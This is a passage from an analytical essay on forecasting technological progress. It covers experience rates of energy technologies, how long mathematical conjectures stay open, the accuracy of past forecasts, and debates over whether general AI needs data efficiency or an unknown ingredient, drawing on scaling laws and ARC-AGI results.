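Word counts are a crude measure. Aircraft had the highest count, which seems right, but CT and MRI scanners had some of the lowest, although both are intricate machines. Their parts may interact less than expected, or inventors in medical imaging may write differently. The two researchers also had to leave out genome sequencing because chemical formulas in the patents distorted the count.

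They did have a physical reason to expect a pattern. The engineer Daniel Whitney had argued that chip designers can isolate components because each handles very little power. In high-power machines, side effects grow with the power, and limits on weight and space force designers to make one part serve several functions. Such machines may be harder to improve for reasons that redesign cannot remove.

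### Experience rates of energy technologies

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published experience rates for energy technologies and sorted the technologies by design complexity and by how much builders have to customise them. A solar module is simple and is much the same in India as in Switzerland. A wind turbine falls somewhere in between. Nuclear plants are complex, and biomass plants need a lot of customisation because their design depends on the fuel.

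Malhotra and Schmidt argue that simple, standardised products get cheaper fastest. IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020) gives their reasons. Engineers cannot easily simulate a very complex plant or test it in a laboratory, so they have to learn from full-size plants in operation. Much of what they learn at one site is useless at the next if each site needs its own design.

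In an interview with Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggested judging a technology's complexity by whether upgrading one part means other parts have to change. A phone will work with a bigger battery of the same voltage, so it counts as fairly simple despite its many components. A wind turbine may fall apart if only its blades are lengthened. This dependence between parts is close to what d measures in the model, but Malhotra and Schmidt had no standard scale for it, and they call for better measures in their paper.

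Complicated manufacturing, by contrast, may help costs fall faster. Schmidt told Roberts that making a solar module takes hundreds of steps, each of which could be made cheaper, whereas making a stone axe takes very few. *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024) found that the costs of lithium-ion batteries tended to fall faster in complex processes, such as assembling cells, than in simple ones, such as making metal foil. The paper had no formal measure of complexity either.

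Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, compared energy technologies by unit size. Smaller units had higher experience rates, and size accounted for about a third of the variation in those rates. Technologies with cheaper units also spread faster, though unit cost explained only about a fifth of the variation in speed. The faster learning probably comes from repetition, since a factory can make thousands of solar modules in the time it takes to build one reactor. In the model, large units reduce the number of attempts, and complexity reduces the gain from each attempt. Size and complexity are hard to separate because, among the products that consumers and industry use, the more expensive ones also had more parts.

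Most of the rates below come from Developments Today's *A new warning for fusion's future economics*. The fusion prediction comes from Tang and colleagues (2026), who wrote in Nature Energy that other forecasters usually assume a rate of 8 to 20 per cent.

| Technology | Cost reduction per doubling | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 23% | 2.7 |
| Space launch | 21% | 2.9 |
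| Lithium-ion batteries | 20% | 3.1 |
| Onshore wind | 12% | 5.4 |
| Fusion plants (predicted) | 2% to 8% | 34 to 8 |
| Nuclear fission | 2% | 34 |
| Geothermal plants | −20% | Costs have risen |

Space launch does not fit the pattern. Rockets are large and their parts depend closely on one another, yet *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost per kilogram fell by 0.34 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in the total payload ever launched, or about 21 per cent per doubling. Estimates for nuclear fission also disagree. Wilson and colleagues give it a strongly negative rate, and *The structure of technological learning* reports that reactor costs have risen globally, with South Korea a partial exception.

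The geothermal figure shows why a low rate is not always due to complexity. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) lists all 514 geothermal plants built over seventy years and gives costs for 206 of them. Worldwide, costs rose by about 20 per cent with each doubling of capacity (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 41 per cent), while in the United States they fell by 18 per cent. The 51 experts whom Mueller and colleagues interviewed blamed complex projects and varied geology, but also pointed out that developers had used the best sites first, which would raise costs even if engineers were learning quickly.

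All these rates describe technologies that already exist, so they apply mainly to the remaining work, especially when the milestone includes a price. Suppose the first commercial fusion plants produce electricity at twice the price that buyers will pay. At an experience rate of 20 per cent, total capacity would have to grow about ninefold to halve the cost. It would have to grow about 320-fold at 8 per cent and about 20-billion-fold at 2 per cent, so in practice experience alone would never be enough at the lowest rate.

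The rates can also affect when a technology first arrives, if the missing precondition is a gradual improvement in something that already exists, as lighter engines were for flight. They cannot be used to predict when someone will make a discovery that nobody has yet made in any form.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics has better records of first arrivals, because we know when a conjecture was posed and often when it was settled. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a 2020 study for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal used conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The study used a Kaplan–Meier estimate, which includes conjectures that are still open. Counting only the settled ones would make the typical wait look too short.

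The results fit a half-life of 117 years, which the study rounds to about 100. At that rate, mathematicians settled about 0.6 per cent of the open conjectures each year, or 6 per cent in a decade. The curve is exponential, so a conjecture that had been open for 150 years was about as likely to be settled in the next year as one that had been open for 20. In this sample, a long history of failure did not by itself indicate a longer remaining wait.

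Wikipedia mentions conjectures that people remember, and Bergal lists several ways this could bias the result. Very hard problems become famous, which makes the estimated half-life too long for problems in general. Old conjectures may be easier to remember if someone eventually proved them, which would make the estimate too short.

AI has since changed the pace of progress. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI models solved more than half of the research problems in a test called First Proof, with varying amounts of human help. The mathematician Timothy Gowers once predicted that computers would revolutionise pure mathematics "during the next century". The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that GPT 5.6 Pro has twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem that Gowers had spent considerable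 time on.

The half-life of 117 years therefore describes how long famous problems lasted when only people worked on them, and is no longer a good estimate for problems open today. If AI raised the yearly rate of solutions tenfold, the half-life would fall to about 12 years. Nobody has measured the new rate on a comparable set of problems, and the problems AI has solved are a biased sample because failed attempts attract less attention.

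Some open problems also turned out to be more neglected than hard, so how long a problem stays open depends partly on how many people have tried to solve it. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, many of them obscure. Scientific American reports that most of the early AI help with them amounted to a powerful literature search, although in at least two cases a model found an original proof with little human input. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that one of the most active contributors to a website about these problems works for a customer service company and never finished a master's degree in mathematics.

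The new base rate does not easily apply to physical machines. An AI model can attempt a proof thousands of times and a computer can check the result, but a fusion experiment still needs a large facility with many magnets.

### Whether forecasts err early or late

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army judged whether each forecast had come true, with partial credit for near misses. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

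These scores are of little use for identifying forecasts that set a technology's arrival too late. Nearly all the statements predicted that something would exist by 2020, so a forecast counted as a success even if the technology arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, an omission they call a profound limitation. They could detect almost no error except optimism, which they found in roughly a quarter of cases.

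Forecasts score much lower on a stricter test. Fye and colleagues checked forecasts that named a year, and accepted an error of up to 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that year, so a twenty-year forecast could be six years out in either direction. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. A project by William Halal reported average errors of "+3/-1 years" for forecasts ten years ahead. If the plus sign means late arrival, its forecasters were slightly optimistic.

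Forecasters have often been too pessimistic about solar power. Slides from a webinar of the International Association for Energy Economics compare the International Energy Agency's (IEA) forecasts of solar growth with the much faster growth that followed. By 2017 solar power cost less than experts had predicted for 2030. But in 2024 the IEA projected that geothermal costs could fall by up to 80 per cent by 2035, even though Mueller and colleagues found that these costs had been rising. Forecasters of fusion costs also assume faster learning than Tang and colleagues think likely.

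Forecasters may assume a moderate rate of progress for every technology, which would make them too pessimistic about simple, standardised products and too optimistic about complex plants. Three examples cannot establish this, and two of them concern costs that nobody can check yet. If this is right, forecasters have reason to predict faster progress for simple products as well as slower progress for complex plants.

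Measured trends also help forecasters. Kott and Perconti cite Richard Albright's review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright suggested that forecasters could extrapolate from steady improvements in computing that were already visible in 1967.

### How far complexity should move a forecast

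Basnet and Magee's correlation implies that, if both quantities follow bell curves, a technology whose parts interact more than is typical will improve more slowly than is typical roughly 69 per cent of the time. A forecaster who began at 50 per cent should therefore move to about that figure. This is a much larger shift than the move to 51 per cent in the earlier example of a list of unsolved problems, but there will still be many exceptions. Unit size deserves similar weight, but a forecaster should not count both in full, because large units also tend to be complex.

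Complexity could slow progress more than the data suggest. *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies*, which covers 655 technologies, finds that complex ones involve more research and more collaboration, and this extra effort may offset some of the slowdown.

The evidence is weaker for a technology's first arrival. Interlocking parts can delay a first working version for the same reason that they slow later improvement. For example, the tail that the Wrights added to their glider caused spins. But a first version only has to work, and its builders may need far fewer successful changes than a manufacturer who wants to cut costs tenfold.

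A sceptic can strengthen the case by showing that engineers cannot change one part without redesigning others and will get few full-scale attempts. Both claims are about a particular design, so the sceptic needs to know what the design will look like before, for example, counting how many of its parts interlock.

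## General AI and the abilities of the brain that machines lack

Engineers have not agreed on a design for general AI, so sceptics often reason from the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. They usually argue that general AI must be far off because nobody can reproduce some property X that evolution took a long time to give the brain. Kokotajlo attacked this argument in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

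Longs, the essay's pessimist, gives examples that Kokotajlo took from a friend's comments on a draft. Artificial neural networks learn by backpropagation, which traces each error back through the network and adjusts the connections, while the brain probably learns differently. A map of the brain's neurons and connections may leave out important things, such as chemical signals. Brains also grow new neurons and can move a function to another region after an injury.

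### Why evolution produces complicated brains

Kokotajlo replied with a thought experiment in which a fairly simple neural network, ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. He argued that in that case human brains would still be as complex, efficient and mysterious as they are, because natural selection would favour such brains even if a simple, wasteful design could do the same work.

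One reason is energy. A brain uses about 20 watts and a resting body about 100, so a brain that used ten times as much energy would bring the total to about 280 watts and require nearly three times as much food. A bigger head would also make birth more dangerous. A childhood ten times as long would provide more experience but give an animal many more chances to die before it reproduced, so instincts that reduce the need to learn are valuable. Such refinements take almost no extra resources to find, because evolution is already testing millions of animals over millions of generations. Kokotajlo also suggested that much of the brain's complexity may have nothing to do with ability. A pure general learner might be very capable but have no interest in reproducing, so some of the complexity may exist to give the animal goals that lead it to reproduce.

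Few of these limits apply to an engineered machine, which can fill a building and doesn't have to survive while it develops. The time evolution took is a poor guide here, as it was for the 1903 editorial that reasoned from birds. But the reply does not establish that a simple design exists, and Kokotajlo did not claim that it does. The reply is most convincing for properties such as low energy use, which an animal needs but a machine may not, and less convincing for properties that would help any learner, such as the ability to learn from a few examples.

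A reader of the essay objected that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved in only one species. This is weak evidence that intelligence is the harder problem. Few animals could get enough food to support such a brain, and the first species to develop one may make it harder for a second to do so. Something that is hard to evolve also isn't necessarily hard to engineer, since no animal has wheels but people were making them thousands of years ago.

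Veedrac, the reader who had argued with Kokotajlo about fusion, thought that sceptics rarely relied on the brain's complexity alone. In his view, they could point to what machines visibly failed to do. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, clearly lacked parts of human thinking, and making models bigger did not seem to add them. Kokotajlo's point about evolution does not answer this argument, which makes no appeal to nature.

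### Data efficiency as a better argument

*Data efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Kokotajlo, borrowing from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, used it to show what a good argument from a missing ability would look like.

He first argued that transformative AI would have to learn quickly. Machines can learn from huge numbers of examples to drive lorries or answer calls, but AI that only did such work would not be transformative. Transformative AI would have to do things like run companies, lead armies, design chips and write papers on AI theory. A slow learner would make many damaging mistakes while gaining experience of these jobs, and by the time it had enough, the world might have changed and made its skills obsolete.

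The sketch then argued that the lag would last decades. Researchers had already tried for decades to make machines learn as efficiently as people. Larger networks need fewer examples, but on the measured trend, even networks a few thousand times larger would still learn less efficiently than people. Researchers could use computing power to search for a better design, but evolution's search was so long that a modest increase in computing power would probably not be enough. There was also no obvious reason why efficient learning should require a network the size of a brain, so if decades of work on small networks had not achieved it, another decade of work on large ones probably would not either.

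Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had made up claims that he would find persuasive if they were true, had not checked them, and suspected that some were false. He also thought that someone in 1895 could have made equally plausible arguments about the energy efficiency and control of flying machines. Aeroplanes turned out not to need a bird's energy efficiency, and control did not take long to achieve.

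A counterexample to one of the claims soon appeared. Late in 2021, a system called EfficientZero matched or beat human testers on a typical Atari video game after the equivalent of two hours' play. One reader's remark that this seemed to have eliminated the decades-long lag was premature. EfficientZero gets more from each hour by replaying its recordings and planning ahead with a learned model of the game, which takes a lot of computing. It was also learning simple games with a running score, and nobody scores a company director's day-to-day decisions that way.

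### Necessary by a certain date

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the essay's logic but expected transformative AI later than Kokotajlo did. Kokotajlo asked whether data efficiency was the reason. Shah did predict that neural networks would not reach human data efficiency in training. He trusted the measured trends and thought evolution could build into the brain prior knowledge that engineers would find hard to copy, so machines would need more data to compensate.

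During this exchange Kokotajlo noticed a point in the sceptic's favour that he was embarrassed to have missed. A network that uses data inefficiently takes more computing power to train. General AI may eventually be possible without human data efficiency, but general AI that arrives soon may need it, because nobody will have enough computing power by then to do without it.

For example, suppose that training a wasteful general AI takes 10,000 times as much computing power as engineers can afford today, and that the amount they can afford grows fourfold every year. They could train it in about six and a half years. Until then data efficiency is necessary, so a sceptic would be right to say that general AI cannot arrive without it within five years, but wrong to say this about the next twenty. Kokotajlo's point therefore supports forecasts over short periods, but not the case for a delay of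 several decades. It also assumes that the wasteful route needs only more computing power, when it may also need data that nobody has.

The two also disagreed about how fast efficiency would improve. Kokotajlo had heard from people in the field that known techniques could make training far more efficient than GPT-3's. Shah replied that a thousandfold improvement would let someone train a model as good as GPT-3 for about $1,000, and offered ten-to-one odds against anyone doing so within a year. Kokotajlo proposed a bet on a hundredfold improvement by 2030, but Shah also expected that improvement. When they ran their versions of Cotra's forecasting model with the same optimistic assumption about how much experience each training example requires, Shah got a median date of 2041 for transformative AI and Kokotajlo got 2031.

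### Why a bigger network cannot replace missing data

The trends that Shah trusted are *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. A blogger called nostalgebraist explained in the discussion that a model's error depends on both its size and the amount of training data, and that whichever is scarcer limits how far the error can fall. By the formula they were discussing, a network with 10¹⁵ parameters (adjustable connections) trained on 10¹² tokens (word fragments) would do only slightly better than one with 10¹² parameters trained on the same text.

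A simpler formula, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, makes this easy to calculate. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, then:

*prediction error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28*

The first term is error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Increasing N shrinks only the second term, and increasing D shrinks only the third. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel used this separation to respond to people who expect larger models to learn as efficiently as humans. He estimated that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, compared with 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) in a brain, and that a person's language input is about 200 million tokens.

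| Parameters | Tokens | Error due to size | Error due to data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.020 | 0.094 | 1.80 |
| 100 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.007 | 0.094 | 1.79 |
| 5 trillion | 200 million | 0.020 | 1.946 | 3.66 |
| Unlimited | 200 million | 0 | 1.946 | 3.64 |

A network with as many parameters as a brain has synapses would match the smaller one with about 36 per cent less text. This reduction is tiny compared with the gap between networks and people, who manage with less than a ten-thousandth of the text. If trained on only as many words as a person encounters, even an infinitely large network would do no better than one with only 10 million parameters trained on 300 billion tokens.

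The last two rows of the table are only illustrative, because they apply the formula to far smaller amounts of text than the researchers used to fit it. The formula also describes one family of networks, trained on each text roughly once. Repeating the text, choosing it better or changing the network's design would give different numbers. The calculation therefore supports the claim in Kokotajlo's sketch that size alone will not close the gap, but it doesn't estimate how long a better design will take.

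Scaling laws also do not show how much data a brain should need. Kokotajlo briefly thought that a network with the brain's roughly 10¹⁵ connections would need about 10¹⁵ pieces of data. Nostalgebraist pointed out that the two numbers matched only because of the unit chosen. If a piece of data is a passage of a thousand tokens instead of a single token, the same curve gives 10¹².

### How machines compare with children

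Children receive 10 million to 100 million words during early development, while developers often train large models on 1 trillion to 10 trillion, according to *Baby Scale* (2026). The models therefore get between 10,000 and a million times as many. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023) had earlier estimated a ratio of 1,000 to 100,000. The ratio has probably grown since then, because developers have kept adding text.

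These ratios compare how much text developers use with how much children hear, and a developer with plenty of text has little reason to use less. A fairer comparison is to train small models on amounts of text that a child might hear. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) finds that models trained on 100 million words or less do not consistently reach human level on any test of grammar. On one test, a better design made more difference than a tenfold increase in text. The test asks which of two nearly identical sentences is grammatical, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, scored 0.75 after 100 million words, while a newer design called ELC-BERT scored 0.80 after 10 million.

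Children also seem to get better at learning over time. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) compares how the vocabularies of children and language models grow as they hear or read more words. Children hear at most about 30 to 40 million words by the age of three, and their word learning speeds up. Language models' word learning does not, even when researchers train them on speech addressed to children.

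Children also see, touch and hear the world, and Frank lists this rich experience as one possible explanation for the gap. Patel doubts that it is what makes people intelligent. He points out that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less language than his figure of 200 million tokens, and are just as intelligent as anyone else. Another possible explanation is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to store detailed knowledge in the strengths of 100 trillion connections, but it could encode a good learning procedure and some rough wiring. A sceptic would say that machines lack both.

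The sceptic has been right so far about training from scratch, and the gap is still enormous. The claim that general AI needs human data efficiency now looks weaker. Kokotajlo's sketch included papers on theory among the work a slow learner could not do, yet models trained on trillions of words now produce original mathematics. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by Levent Alpöge working with Anthropic's model Claude. The sketch overlooked copying. Every person has to learn a profession from the beginning, but a company can train a model once and run as many copies as it likes, so it can use far more training than would be practical for one worker. Copying does not help where nobody has enough data to train even one model.

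### Abilities that sceptics named in advance

Another way to judge arguments from a missing ability is to track specific abilities that people named and built tests for before machines had them.

| Missing ability | Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense in understanding language | Winograd schemas, 2011 | 58% (2016) | 90% (2019) |
| Learning a new kind of puzzle | ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | about 20% (2020) | 88% (2024), 98.5% (2026) |
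| Learning harder puzzles | ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | 3% (2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) |
| Working out an unfamiliar game | ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | under 1% (March 2026) | 81.2% standard setup, 100% with stored reasoning (late 2026) |

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the first test in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, who had published an example in the 1970s. A *Winograd schema* is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar does not help, so a reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases. Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern argued that a machine that correctly identified what the pronoun referred to would very probably be showing what we would call thinking in a person.

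In a 2016 contest the best program got 58 per cent on a preliminary set of pronoun questions, where guessing would have got about 45. In 2019, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI further trained a language model on tens of thousands of similar sentences and got 90 per cent on the original schemas, close to human scores. But the same kind of model scored only 79 per cent on a new collection from which the researchers had removed questions with statistical giveaways, while people scored 94. Machines had passed the original test before they had the ability it was meant to measure, and general AI did not follow in 2019 either. Davis and Morgenstern later co-wrote a paper in which they accepted that machines had beaten the challenge but denied that the machines had acquired common sense.

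François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a test that a machine could not pass by training on more text. He argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, and that high scores on familiar tasks are weak evidence of it. In his puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, infers the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

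For five years machines did badly on the first set of puzzles. Then in December 2024 a test version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 76 per cent, or 88 with far more computing. Chollet said it was not AGI, and that people would know AGI had arrived when nobody could invent tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. In March 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released a second set. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle in it, though this does not mean that a typical person could solve them all. The public version of o3 scored about 3 per cent on this set.

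That obstacle lasted little more than a year. Entries in the foundation's contest have to run offline on limited hardware. The winner scored 24 per cent in 2025, according to ARC Prize, and 91.25 per cent in 2026, according to Faisal. Commercial models, which do not face the contest's limits, reached 95.8 per cent on 17 November 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

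ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player must find out what the controls do, work out the goal and then reach it, and the score depends on how many actions this takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public for comparison. Before the launch, it expected machines to need far more actions than people even when they succeeded, so the games directly tested one kind of data efficiency.

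In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, and about half as many on average (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Training it took a vast amount of text, but it could then learn a new game from less experience than a person needs. Sceptics who say that machines learn inefficiently now have to specify whether they mean the original training or learning a new task afterwards.

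The result depends heavily on the software around the model. *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the two setups that ARC Prize uses. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other, called the provider adapter, the software also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The comparison with human players comes from the provider adapter.

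| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup, with 81.2 per cent in the results Faisal reports from 4 December. OpenAI had complained in July that this setup discarded its earlier model's reasoning, which helped explain why the model struggled to learn over time. The complaint is reasonable, since human players remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. Whichever side is right, the model seemed to lack an ability in July partly because it lacked memory, which engineers could supply without improving the model itself.

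The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on the 99.9 per cent score. ARC Prize would not call GPT-6 Astra AGI. The foundation's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it had said from the start that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. OpenAI's own definition of AGI concerns economically valuable work, but the company published no score for Astra on GDPval, its test of such work (EconoTimes, 2026). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a definition that requires AGI to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost, and a score on puzzle games is very little evidence of that.

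The difference in cost is also similar to the difference between birds and aeroplanes. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. It spent about $19,000 on the run through the hidden games that gave Astra its best score. That price includes much more than electricity, but Astra solved the games even though it is clearly still far less energy-efficient than the brain.

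### What critics predicted

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs *symbolic world models*, explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can reason with. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra writes such descriptions. In one game, it developed a shorthand to record the length of each mechanism and the order in which to move them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this extraordinarily vindicating.

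Marcus has a point, since Astra's success is some evidence that symbolic models are necessary, or at least very useful, for such games. But a necessary ability delays a milestone only if it arrives late, and this one appeared in a commercial product while leading laboratories were still scaling up large neural networks. Marcus also says that outsiders know little about how Astra works and that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world.

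Critics have good reason to distrust the scores themselves. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed a model correctly using the puzzles' standard colour codes although nobody had given it the codes, which suggests that its training data included ARC puzzles. Hidden test puzzles prevent a model from memorising answers, but they do not stop developers from training it on thousands of similar puzzles. The Winograd schemas failed as a test in much the same way.

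Still, a model that had only learned the format of the first ARC puzzles should have kept failing on the later tests. The delays have also become shorter. The Winograd schemas lasted about eight years, ARC-AGI-1 about five, ARC-AGI-2 at most fifteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months if the provider adapter counts. All of the abilities tested may well be necessary for general AI, but none of them justified forecasting a delay of several decades. Solving the tests did not produce general AI, so anyone who had treated one of them as the last obstacle would have forecast it too early.

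The remaining obstacles may not all fall as fast. Test designers choose abilities that they can score automatically, and these are the easiest to train because a model can practise millions of times and get a clear result each time. The abilities still missing are likely to be harder to measure. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth test, on inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

### Physical skill and learning on the job

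Robots do not have an internet's worth of experience to learn from. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel argues that inefficient learning is holding robotics back, since even millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for complex, open-ended tasks. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of everyday physical experience as training. The data-efficiency argument still largely holds for robotics, because a bigger network cannot make up for missing data and each extra hour of practice requires a real machine. Simulation may help, as it did for the neural network that learned to control a tokamak, although a kitchen is harder to simulate than a magnetic field.

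Learning on the job also differs from a test. An employee spends months learning how a particular firm works, and the firm has only one set of records to learn from. Most companies do not retrain a model for each customer, so the model has to rely on notes. One of the top-ranked systems in the 2026 ARC contest suggests how much a model can do with them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that play each unfamiliar game without updating their network on what they learn. They try a few actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files they can consult later. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using a single graphics processor for nine hours. A job that lasts a year would produce far more notes, many of them out of date, and would seldom reveal so quickly that a guess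 was wrong.

Whether AI needs physical skill depends on the milestone. Kokotajlo pointed out that AI could be transformative without matching people at everything. It could, for instance, be a very powerful research tool, which would not need hands. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition requires robots. But if the research tool came first, engineers could use it to develop the robots, so the slow progress of robotics until then would be a poor guide to how much longer the robots would take.

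## General AI and the ingredient nobody has identified

Common sense, data efficiency and skill at unfamiliar games could all be defined and tested. Other sceptics argue that general AI needs at least one fundamental idea that nobody has had yet, and some admit they cannot say what it is.

The argument that general AI lacks a necessary ingredient is hard to check because nobody has identified the ingredient. Researchers can't test directly whether it is necessary by looking for a way to do without it. They also can't measure progress towards it, so its lag is unknown. The sceptics have to argue indirectly, by giving reasons to think that something is missing and then estimating how long unknown discoveries take.

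### Benson-Tilsen's argument

The AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated the question in writing in 2025. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen argued that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, which computer hardware does not contain by default, just as a pile of steel is not by default a bridge. Benson-Tilsen saw no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of these ideas, and concluded that forecasters should spread the probability of AGI over many decades.

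He gave three signs that something is missing. Language models do badly on truly novel tasks, they need far more data than people, and a person who knew everything a model knows could do much more with it. He also thinks children form most concepts themselves. A child works out what a chair is and then attaches the word to it, whereas a model mostly copies the concept from human text.

Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the leading companies' current work produces AGI by 2030 at less than 4 per cent. In 2023 he had given a median date of about 2075. He has also said that anyone who gives AGI by 2029 less than a 0.05 per cent chance is overconfident.

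In the discussion under *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a reader asked him which new ability would make him expect AGI sooner. He named deep understanding, such as finding new analogies for an idea and reshaping the idea to fit new facts. But he said a single example of a model making an analogy would not impress him without more context, because he was interested in a phenomenon he understood "at most pre-theoretically".

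That answer is honest, but it makes the claim hard to refute. Benson-Tilsen also argues that when a model does something impressive, people should conclude partly that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. This was true of chess, which computers mastered without becoming generally intelligent. But if people explained every success this way, no success could count as evidence against the claim.

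Suppose someone is 70 per cent confident that an idea needed for general AI is missing, and thinks AI has a 30 per cent chance of producing original mathematics if it is missing and a 90 per cent chance if it is not. If AI then produces original mathematics, that person's confidence should fall to 44 per cent by Bayes' rule. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to succeed either way can stay at 70 per cent, but then cannot count its earlier failures at mathematics as evidence that an idea was missing.

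Whether the missing idea is necessary also depends on how the milestone is defined. Benson-Tilsen means a mind that can keep generating new ideas without limit, and he expects AI to eliminate millions of jobs within ten years even without such a mind. If the milestone were instead AI that can do most valuable work, the missing idea might not be necessary, even if he is right that it is missing.

### Two candidates for the missing idea

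Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, proposed a more specific ingredient in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He argued that machines need a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of actions and could be learned largely by watching the world. He has also argued that a language model's errors compound because it produces one word at a time. If each word has a small chance of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, long answers will almost always fail, just as long runs do on an uncorrected quantum computer. But a model can recover if it detects and corrects its mistakes, as current reasoning models often do. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, LeCun said human-level AI would take at least a decade.

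Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the missing idea is the way the brain learns. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as about 100 million similar units that all use one learning method. The brain's design has to fit in a small genome, and evolution changed it little after the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Yet that design enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but none has produced a simulation with a practical use.

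The brain shows that a much more efficient way of learning exists, but not that general AI needs it, just as birds proved that flight was possible without proving that flapping was necessary. Byrnes bases his claim of necessity on a separate belief that language models will never reach *superintelligence*, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He says he will not argue for that belief in the essay.

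He answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable idea. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in profitable fields, but cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples. He also points to the mathematics of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

Byrnes expects the new kind of AI in "probably 5 to 25 years", which from 2025 means between 2030 and 2050. He left that range unchanged when he added a note to the essay in July 2026, but he has changed how he describes language models. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he should never have said they would "plateau", because chess engines also keep improving without becoming general. He now says only that they will never match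 the brain in some respects. He also conceded that he would have underestimated them if forced to guess in advance.

### Rapid progress after a late discovery

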